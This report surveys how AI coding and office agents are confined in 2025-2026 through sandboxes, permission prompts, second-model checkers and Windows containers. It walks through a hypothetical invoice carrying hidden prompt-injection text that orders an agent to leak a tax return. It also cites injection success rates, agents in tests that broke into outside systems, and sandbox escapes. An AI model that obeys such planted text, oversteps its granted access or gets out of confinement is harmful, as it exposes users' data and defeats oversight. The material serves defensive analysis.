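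Windows has been the hardest operating system for makers of coding agents to sandbox. Haugland wrote that most of its sandboxing mechanisms suit browsers and do not support general developer tools, and that Cursor was working with Microsoft on better ones. Google has improved the Windows sandbox in Antigravity CLI, the successor to Gemini CLI. Mynavi News' *Google「Antigravity CLI」、Windowsのサンドボックスを管理者権限なしで利用可能に* (2026) reported that a 5 October update let the sandbox work without administrator rights, and that Python, Git and the package installer npm now ran inside it.

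Antigravity matters because consumer accounts lost access to Gemini CLI on 18 June 2026, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, though customers with paid keys can still use it (Google, 2026). Starry Hope's October 2026 guide, *Antigravity CLI (agy) on a Chromebook*, found that the new agent asks before it runs a command or creates a file.

Among smaller products, the code editor Zed turned its agent's sandbox on by default, with limits close to those of Codex.

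### Fixing a test and publishing the change

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code to repair a failing test in an online shop and publish the repair. The project is in one folder on a Mac, its tests need a database that runs in a container, and the team keeps its code on GitHub, a service for sharing code. The developer has turned the sandbox on and has not yet approved any exceptions. On Anthropic's account of what works in the sandbox, the job would go like this:

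1. The agent searches the code and runs the tests. Both work without a prompt. If the project uses the test tool Jest, the agent has to switch off a helper that is incompatible with the sandbox.
2. The tests stop because a package is missing, so the agent runs `npm install` to download it. The developer has to approve the package server's domain, either for this session or permanently. If npm also needs to write to a folder outside the project, the developer has to add that folder to the settings.
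3. The agent tries to start the database with Docker, the usual tool for running containers. Docker does not work in the sandbox at all, so the developer has to let the command run outside it.
4. The tests try to connect to the database. On a Mac the sandbox blocks connections to other programs on the same machine until the developer changes a setting. On Linux that setting has no effect, and the tests have to run outside the sandbox.
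5. The agent corrects the price calculation and runs the tests again, perhaps ten times. These commands need no approval. Edits made with Claude Code's own file tool may still need it, depending on the developer's settings.
6. The agent records the change with `git commit`, which works. In Codex this step would need approval, because Git records a commit in the `.git` folder and Codex makes that folder read-only.
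7. The agent sends the change to GitHub. If the project uses SSH, a common way of connecting with a stored login key, this fails on a Mac even after the developer approves GitHub's domain. The developer can change the project to HTTPS and an access token, or let Git's network commands run outside the sandbox.
8. The agent opens a *pull request*, which asks colleagues to review the change, with GitHub's tool `gh`. On a Mac the tool may be unable to verify the server's certificate inside the sandbox. Outside it, `gh` works with the developer's user authority and stored credentials.

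The sandbox restricts five of the eight steps. The agent can find and correct the error freely, but each step that touches the rest of the machine or the internet needs a decision on whether to allow it. Mac developer tools such as SourceTree and Coda had the same difficulty. Apple controlled their exceptions, whereas the agent's user can grant exceptions directly.

The exceptions can outlast the task, however. If a developer excludes Docker from the sandbox, every later Docker command runs with the user's authority, not only the one that started the database. Anthropic recommends narrow exceptions and suggests trying approval for one more folder or domain before removing a tool from the sandbox. It is doubtful that people follow this advice, given how many Claude Code users had allowed whole interpreters. Linux packagers who gave a program the entire home folder were in much the same position,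 since broad access fixes the immediate failure and prevents later ones.

Failed commands also waste time. When Cursor's engineers first tested agents in the sandbox, the model often kept retrying a blocked command without asking for more access. Krstić had seen conventional programs do this too, and their developers had to fix the code. Cursor only had to change the command output that the model read, adding the reason for each failure and sometimes a recommendation to ask for permission. The agents then recovered from failures much better, and their scores on Cursor's internal tests improved significantly.

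### Other ways through the blocked steps

Some makers have rearranged the agent's work so that it needs fewer exceptions to the sandbox's rules. The version of Codex that runs on OpenAI's servers can download packages from the network and use any stored secrets during set-up. OpenAI then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline unless the user enables internet access.

Claude Code's web version keeps login credentials out of the sandbox. When the agent sends a change to GitHub, a proxy outside the sandbox attaches the credential only after checking that the change is going to the right branch (a separate line of work on the code). This resembles a powerbox, since a trusted part outside the sandbox performs a specific action for the confined program. Anthropic has added a similar feature to the version that runs on the developer's machine. Commands receive a placeholder instead of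 the credential, and the proxy substitutes the real one when it forwards a request to an approved site. On a Mac, this works only for credentials in environment variables, and listed credential files are blocked.

Docker Sandboxes, a free tool from Docker, runs a coding agent in a small virtual machine with its own kernel and its own copy of Docker, so the agent can start containers without reaching the developer's system. Docker lets agents run there without approval prompts by default, because the virtual machine is the boundary. The developer still has to decide which files, sites and secrets to share with the sandbox. OpenAI warns that when Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox off, a malicious project could still steal anything inside the container, including the user's Codex credentials.

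### The case that a sandbox saves effort

Anthropic argued in 2025 that sandboxing a coding agent made it both safer and more convenient to use. If the operating system limits what a command can do, the agent can run it without asking. The user sets the boundary once and answers questions only when the agent needs to cross it. OpenAI likewise calls its default sandbox the "low-friction mode" for local work.

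Two makers have put numbers on the saving:

| Who measured | What they compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2025 | Approval prompts in its own staff's use of Claude Code | 84 per cent fewer with the sandbox |
| Cursor, February 2026 | How often agents stopped, with and without the sandbox | Sandboxed agents stopped 40 per cent less often |

Neither company published its data or explained its method in detail. Anthropic's staff may do different work from its customers and may know how to configure the sandbox. Cursor's users may have chosen where to use the sandbox, so the tasks in the two groups may differ. The companies also counted different things, so their figures need not agree.

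A sandbox can block some steps and still remove most permission prompts, because the saving depends on how much of a task happens inside the project. Suppose an agent without a sandbox asks before each of 30 commands, five of which need the network or another program. With a sandbox it would ask only before those five, which cuts the prompts by 83 per cent. If a shorter job had eight commands, five of which publish or download something, the sandbox would cut the prompts by less than 40 per cent. A sandbox therefore helps most with long repair jobs and least with releases, set-up and work on live systems.

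The comparison assumes that the alternative to a sandbox is a prompt before every command. A user who turns prompts off has no interruptions or blocked steps, so a sandbox only adds failures for that user. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions began with prompts off. Haugland reported that a third of requests on supported platforms ran with Cursor's sandbox, but the post does not explain why the rest did not. Prompts make a sandbox more attractive than it was in the earlier example of two rival code editors, but only to users who would otherwise put up with the prompts.

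Anthropic later described sandboxing less favourably, as "safe but high-maintenance", because users have to configure each new capability and anything that needs the network or the host system breaks the isolation. In August 2026 it made *auto mode* the default in Claude Code, starting with new sessions on individual and team plans, and left the sandbox off. In auto mode, a second language model checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

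### Checking commands with a second model

Auto mode competes with the sandbox on convenience because it also removes most prompts and needs no initial list of folders or domains. The checking model receives the user's messages and the commands the agent wants to run but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to approve something. If the checking model blocks an action, the agent tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

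In an early test on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of harmless ones. It missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far. Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every command carefully. In the later experiment with paid testers, the check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved, and the testers stopped six that it had allowed.

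Anthropic also examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026. Where users approved commands by hand, 6.3 per cent of these sessions contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the difference may partly reflect who used each one. Because the sample contained only flagged sessions, neither figure measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use.

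None of these tests compared auto mode with a sandbox. An evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs came closest, because it included Codex. Prompt-injection attacks against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts when Codex ran with full access, and in 5.83 per cent when Codex ran in its sandbox and sent requests for more access to a reviewing model. The sandbox's effect cannot be separated from the reviewer's in these results, and OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer before Anthropic published them. The attacks also came partly through a browser connection that Trajectory Labs had built, which a sandbox around shell commands may not cover.

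The two safeguards fail in different ways. The second model can misjudge a command, and its error rate is harder to estimate the more persuasive or unusual the situation is. The operating system enforces a sandbox whatever the model decides, but it does not check whether the user wanted a permitted action, so an agent can delete the wrong files inside the project without breaking any sandbox rule. When it first appeared, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running auto mode in an isolated environment, and Anthropic still advises people to review important changes to live systems themselves.

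Codex can combine a sandbox with a reviewing model. Commands that stay inside the sandbox run without further checks, and requests to leave it can go to the reviewing model instead of the user. This addresses the objection about blocked steps better than either safeguard does alone, because the sandbox handles the repeated testing in step 5 and the reviewer handles the downloads and publishing around it. The reviewer uses extra model calls only for requests to leave the sandbox. Claude Code offers a similar combination, but users have to turn the sandbox on first. Its checking model reviews the sites a command needs and allows access to them for that command only.

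OpenAI's own staff have less choice than its customers. The company's published internal settings turn on the reviewing model and restrict Codex to its two sandboxed modes. Codex can reach expected sites freely but needs approval for unfamiliar ones. An employer can impose such rules on its developers because it would bear the loss from a stolen key or a deleted database, and because the developers cannot switch to a rival product for their work, whereas Coda's customers could buy directly from Panic.

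## Personal and workplace agents and the pressures on their confinement, 2025–2026

Coding agents mostly work in one folder, and version control can undo many of their mistakes. By 2026 other agents were reading people's mail, filling in spreadsheets, operating browsers and sorting files. They work across many programs, and nobody can take back a sent email. Many of their users are not programmers, and those users learn little from a prompt that shows a shell command.

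Three products limit such an agent in different ways. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, runs with the user's authority by default. Anthropic's Claude Cowork ran code in a virtual machine on the user's computer until Anthropic moved the work to its own servers. Microsoft gave agents on Windows their own user account.

All three use *connectors*, add-ons that let an agent read from or act on another program or service, for example by searching a mailbox. A sandbox around the agent's commands does little to restrict a connector to an online mailbox, because the mail is on someone else's server and the user has already granted access to it.

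### OpenClaw and the user's authority

Peter Steinberger built OpenClaw as an assistant that people run on their own hardware, a design Fortune (2026) called "local-first". Users send it requests through messaging services such as iMessage or Discord, and it can control a browser, send email and run commands. Its central program, the *Gateway*, holds the login details, the settings and the connections to those services.

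According to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*, sandboxing is off by default and commands run on the Gateway's machine without prompts. The agent can therefore reach everything the account running the Gateway can. By September 2026, OpenClaw called the default permission mode "Full Access" in its documentation.

OpenClaw's security guide defends the missing prompts as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself" (UX means user experience). The guide assumes that one trusted person uses each Gateway, and that anyone who can change its settings deserves the same trust. On that view, prompts are meant to catch mistakes rather than stop attackers. The project usually closes reports of planted text steering the agent unless the attack also gets past a limit that OpenClaw claims to enforce, such as a sandbox. Under the default settings, few such limits protect the user's files from a hostile email.

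Users can turn on a sandbox, which moves commands and file operations into a container while the Gateway stays outside. In the default Docker set-up, the container has no network access. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes this as an imperfect boundary that should limit the damage when the model "does something dumb".

The guide also offers a strict configuration that takes a minute to apply. It denies the agent shell commands, automation and file tools, which leaves little beyond messaging. The guide advises users to turn tools back on for agents they trust. Someone who wanted help with a folder of receipts would have to loosen the configuration right away.

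OpenClaw's users had little need to ask for wider access, and some changes since release have tightened control over access, though the sandbox has stayed off by default. In March 2026 OpenClaw (2026) began to block plugins and *skills* (files of instructions that teach the agent a task) when its safety scan found dangerous code or failed to finish. Users can override the block with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". In August the project made standing permissions easier to see and withdraw. OpenClaw's release notes describe a page that lists each command a recurring task may run without asking and how often it has done so.

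Hermes Agent, a rival from Nous Research, can also run its commands and file operations in a separate environment if the user sets one up. Dillon Rolnick, the head of Nous, said in a Microsoft announcement that local agents that run continuously "require intentional isolation".

### Claude Cowork's three homes

Anthropic released Cowork in January 2026 as a research preview. According to VentureBeat, the company had noticed developers using Claude Code for almost everything besides code, and built a simpler version for non-developers. A user picks a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. The user's choice limits what Claude can access, much as it limits an application's access in a powerbox.

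Anthropic has since changed where the agent runs, twice:

1. In the early design, according to Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork*, the whole agent ran inside a Linux virtual machine on the user's Mac, and the chosen folders were shared with that machine.
2. By June 2026 the agent itself ran directly on the computer, and only shell commands and code that Claude wrote ran in the virtual machine. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* explains that file access now depended on permission checks in the application.
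3. By late November Cowork ran its tasks on Anthropic's servers. On the individual plans, only tasks that users had started on their computers before 6 October still ran locally.

The second design offered less protection, because a flaw in the application's checks could expose files that the early design had kept out of the virtual machine. But it made Cowork more dependable, since the file and web tools kept working when the virtual machine would not start.

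The move to the servers removed several complaints. At launch, Cowork ran only on the Mac, and its sessions did not carry over to the web or a phone, according to Anthropic's *Cowork, a research preview*. It now also runs on Windows and, in a test version, on Linux, and it keeps working after the user closes the laptop. Harmful code that Claude writes runs on a machine that holds none of the user's other files, but Anthropic stores the user's sessions and working files.

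Cowork still reaches back to the user's computer when a task needs a local file or the user's browser. It does this through the desktop application, and Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* states that Claude can read and write only in folders the user has connected. The same page warns that isolation protects the computer without changing what Claude can do through access the user has granted. For mail and other online services, the permission settings therefore matter more than the sandbox. Users choose a setting for each connector tool and a mode for the whole task:

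| Setting for the tool | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually without an automated check | Runs |
| Needs approval | Asks the user | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Asks the user | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| Blocked | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |

In November 2026 Anthropic was making Auto the default on every plan except Enterprise. In Auto mode, a tool that someone had marked "Needs approval" can run without their approval, which they may not expect. Anthropic added "Always ask" for tools that need a person's decision every time, such as one that sends email. It warned that Claude may still get the same information through another tool that does not ask. In every mode, Cowork asks before permanently deleting a file.

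### A Windows account for the agent

Separating users from one another had protected little on computers with only one user, but Microsoft made that separation useful again by treating the agent as a second user. *Securing AI agents on Windows* (Microsoft, 2025) explained the plan in October 2025, and on 17 November Microsoft began sending the first feature, Copilot Actions, to volunteer testers (Microsoft, 2025). Copilot Actions lets Microsoft's assistant click, type and work on files in other programs.

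The agent works in an *agent workspace*, a separate Windows session with its own desktop, while the user continues working in theirs. According to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025), the setting that creates the workspace is off by default. Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC. Early versions still reflected old assumptions about users, so people who tried to shut down could see a warning that someone else was using the PC.

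The agent can use any program installed for all users. In the first version, turning on the setting also gave it read and write access to the user's Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos folders. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI Agent feature* (2025) reported this on 18 November. Many readers were already hostile to Microsoft's talk of an "agentic" Windows. Maruccia described a reception of "scorn, cursing, and frustration" in *Microsoft explains how Windows 11 will become an agentic OS* and saw no reason for a cautious user to use the feature.

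Microsoft updated its guide on 5 December. In newer test versions, Windows asks for consent before an agent opens the six folders, and the user can choose to allow access always, be asked every time, or refuse. Windows Latest's *Windows 11 AI ask consent to access personal files* (2025) noted that Microsoft had not clearly explained until then how much control users would have. The choice appears to cover all six folders together, so a user who agrees because of a file in Downloads also gives the agent access to Documents.

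The loudest requests from Windows users were for less AI. In Windows Latest's *Microsoft is encouraging developers to build next-gen AI agents for Windows 11* (2026), the site's editor, a programmer who uses Claude Code all the time, wrote that he needed none of what Microsoft was promoting and that a plain terminal was enough. He asked for a single switch to turn off all the AI in Windows. In April, Microsoft went ahead with agents on the taskbar but left them optional, and was removing Copilot buttons from programs such as Notepad, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms AI agents are still coming to the Windows 11 taskbar* (2026).

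Microsoft then built a more general system, *Microsoft Execution Containers* (MXC). It released a preview in the summer of 2026 and the finished version on 7 October, the date given in ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*. A developer or administrator lists the files and network destinations that an agent may use, and Windows enforces the list with one of four kinds of container:

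- A *process container* suits quick commands. On Windows it builds on the AppContainer, on macOS it uses Seatbelt and on Linux Bubblewrap.
- A *session container* gives the agent its own account and desktop, like the agent workspace.
- A Linux container runs Linux tools on Windows.
- A *micro-VM*, still experimental, is a small virtual machine for riskier work.

For coding agents, Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* recommends the setup that Codex and Claude Code already use: the agent runs in the user's session, and its commands can run in containers. MXC's permissions are finer than the workspace's, which apply to six folders. In Microsoft's example, an agent that updates a website can edit the site's code but can only read the server's settings.

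### One hostile invoice

Suppose a user asks each agent to read the invoices in the Downloads folder, enter the amounts in a spreadsheet, and email the spreadsheet to an accountant. One invoice contains hidden text telling the agent to send last year's tax return, which is in Documents, to a stranger. The results below are inferred from the documented settings, not tested. They assume that the agent tries to follow the hidden instruction and can send email.

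| | Can it open the tax return? | What could stop the email? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, default settings | Yes | No prompt or sandbox |
| Cowork, with only Downloads connected | No, but it could send the invoices | In Manual mode, a prompt, unless the mail tool is on "Always allow"; in Auto mode, usually an automated check |
| Windows agent workspace, after the user has agreed to file access | Yes | Any permission prompt for the mail connector |

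Cowork does best because the user chose one folder. If the user had connected the whole home folder to avoid choosing again, Cowork could open the tax return. On Windows, the consent prompt no longer protects the tax return, because the user has already agreed to share the folders to get the invoices read. An MXC policy that allowed access only to Downloads would still protect it.

### What competition changed

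OpenClaw showed how much people wanted an agent with few limits. It reportedly collected 100,000 stars, which are bookmarks on GitHub, faster than any project before it. A star takes one click, so the figure measures interest more than use. Large companies reacted to that interest. Steinberger announced on 15 February 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, and Fortune reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him personally. Steinberger had been losing up to $10,000 a month on OpenClaw and wanted OpenAI's newest technology.

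Microsoft built on OpenClaw instead of competing with it. According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, the collaboration started when OpenClaw's creator contacted the company. Microsoft helped write a Windows version, which became a practical test of MXC. In June it also presented Scout, an agent based on OpenClaw that runs in the background, manages the user's calendar and drafts email without being asked. The Windows version of OpenClaw came with separate read and write permissions for each folder and limits on internet and clipboard access, according to IT-Administrator's *Microsoft integriert OpenClaw in Windows 11*.

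Microsoft thus built a workplace agent on OpenClaw, which ran with full user authority, and added confinement. Agents' abilities still spread faster than default confinement. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported that OpenClaw now used MXC on Windows to secure its Gateway, but OpenClaw's general documentation still listed sandboxing as off by default in September.

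Cowork also gained scheduled tasks, memory and control from a phone, which made it more like OpenClaw, though Anthropic may have added these features for its own reasons. When Microsoft relaunched Copilot in September 2026, *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026) illustrated the change with a screenshot of a product called Copilot Cowork, but the shared name does not show whether Microsoft copied anything.

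Anthropic's changes to Cowork followed a pattern already seen in Claude Code, where the company removed prompts before it required a sandbox. In Cowork, it moved the work to isolated servers and made prompts rarer at about the same time. Anthropic said Auto mode let Claude work quickly without interruptions and still have some protection. It advised people to stay close, or switch back to Manual, when a task involved money or messages.

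Steinberger has also defended open defaults on the grounds that people do not use stricter ones. OpenClaw lets a device connect with reduced permissions, and someone reported a flaw of the highest severity that let such a device gain more. In a talk summarised in AI Engineer's *State of the Claw*, Steinberger argued that the flaw mattered little because users almost always have either full access to the Gateway or none. He was defending his project and the summary gives no figures, but if he is right, many users passed over a narrower option.

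### What companies and governments wanted

Companies that buy agents have asked for more control, and agent makers have responded with separate rules for these customers. Manual remained the default for Cowork's enterprise customers in the main product. Administrators can also remove Auto mode, require approval whenever a connector changes something, and switch off connectors that run on employees' machines.

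These buyers want to see what the agent does as well as confine it. In June 2026, Cowork's activity did not appear in a company's audit logs, and security software on an employee's computer could not see inside the virtual machine that served as its sandbox. Anthropic advised companies that rely on such software to consider this before adopting Cowork, and offered a separate monitoring feed.

Microsoft's approach suits such buyers better, since an agent with its own account leaves records under its own name. Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents, will let administrators apply MXC limits to particular agents. Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi* reported that administrators will soon be able to impose limits on process containers whatever the agent's developer has allowed. Microsoft also rents out disposable PCs in its cloud, so that a compromised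 agent never touches an employee's computer. *Microsoft Execution Containers*, the company's announcement of the finished version, gave the commercial reason for these measures, which was that customers felt they had to choose between trusting agents with everything and blocking them, thereby giving up the productivity gains.

OpenClaw leaves customers to do most of the work of confining their agents. Its guide recommends a dedicated machine and separate accounts for a shared team agent, and warns that anyone allowed to message the agent can direct it to use anything it has access to. One command prints the limits in force, and another flags settings that have drifted. Teams can also move coding work to temporary cloud machines whose credentials expire after ten minutes. A team at the United Nations University (UNU) built its own setup, which gives each person an isolated workspace with a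 terminal and a browser, so nobody has to run the agent on a laptop.

Events in 2026 strengthened the case for firmer boundaries. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic each reported that agents in cybersecurity tests had broken into outside organisations' systems, and both companies paused some training or testing while they improved their controls. Although these agents were being tested rather than handling someone's mail, the incidents made it harder to assume that an agent would stay within the limits its maker had set. Microsoft had already cited research on models escaping sandboxes as its reason for planning micro-VMs. Steinberger also reported that, in a test of NemoClaw, NVIDIA's confined version of OpenClaw, an automated security tool soon found several ways out.

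Regulators' influence on the products is harder to trace. Microsoft left the European Economic Area out of the November 2025 release of Copilot Actions, plausibly because of European law, though that is an inference. Keeping a product out of a region also does not settle how to confine it elsewhere.

### Reasons to expect the desktop pattern again

The flyingpenguin security blog post *OpenClaw Creator Makes Strong Case Against OpenClaw* called OpenClaw "Telnet for AI", after an early tool for logging in to other computers that sent passwords unprotected. The post's main criticism was that OpenClaw loaded skills from strangers without signatures, isolation or any check on where they came from. The comparison with plugins is an inference, but the two are closely alike. A skill steers an agent that has all of its user's rights, just as a plugin has all of its editor's rights, and the maker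 of the agent or editor cannot predict what these add-ons will need. OpenClaw later added a scan for dangerous code, but the scan does not isolate skills. Windows by default confines the connectors registered with it, so they resemble plugins less.

Microsoft concedes that a confined agent can do less. It recommends process containers for coding agents but warns that they may be "overly limiting" for long-running work or work that needs a desktop. OpenClaw's strict configuration gives up capability for confinement even more plainly. The Windows Latest editor who preferred a plain terminal might reject even a sandbox that worked well, because he was content as long as he understood what Claude Code was doing.

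Clubic explained that an agent can also get stuck because nobody thought to list a file or service it needs. MXC therefore has three modes. *Enforcement* blocks whatever the list does not allow, *learning* blocks it and records each refusal, and *permissive* allows it and records it. Microsoft's profiler for ordinary Windows programs works in much the same way and misses whatever the tester does not try. The problem is probably worse for agents. A program does roughly the same things every day, while an agent gets a new task each time, so a record of last week's work may be little help in predicting what it needs tomorrow. A developer who tires of the failures can widen the list, as Linux packagers did.

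### Reasons to expect something different

Confining agents disrupts fewer existing habits than sandboxing desktop applications did. This is an inference from the desktop record, and no maker of these products has made the argument in quite this form. Coda's customers lost features they had paid for, whereas Cowork's first users had never had a version that could open every file. This advantage shrinks as people get used to unrestricted agents, and many of Cowork's earliest users presumably came from Claude Code. Agents also have to operate old programs that were not written for them, and Microsoft's workspace gives them access to every program installed for all users.

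Microsoft wrote in its October announcement that an agent "cannot be its own security authority". It argued that the developer or the organisation must set the limits and that something independent of the agent must enforce them. This is easier when one company controls both the agent and the place where it runs. Apple had to persuade thousands of developers to rewrite their programs, while Anthropic moved Cowork from a virtual machine to its own servers within ten months, and no outside developer had to rewrite the agent. But the same control also let Anthropic reduce the number of prompts, and it does not exist for OpenClaw, whose owners decide where it runs.

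The threat is also closer to daily life, because any email or web page that an agent reads can carry an attacker's instructions. Microsoft's guide to the agent workspace warns that hidden text in a document could lead an agent to leak data or install malware, and Anthropic's Cowork automatically checks for such attacks. As with browsers, the maker of a product that reads strangers' text all day has a stronger reason to confine it than the maker of a drawing program had. OpenClaw faces the same threat but has left its sandbox optional. Its users, like those of conventional desktop programs, may never notice a successful attack.
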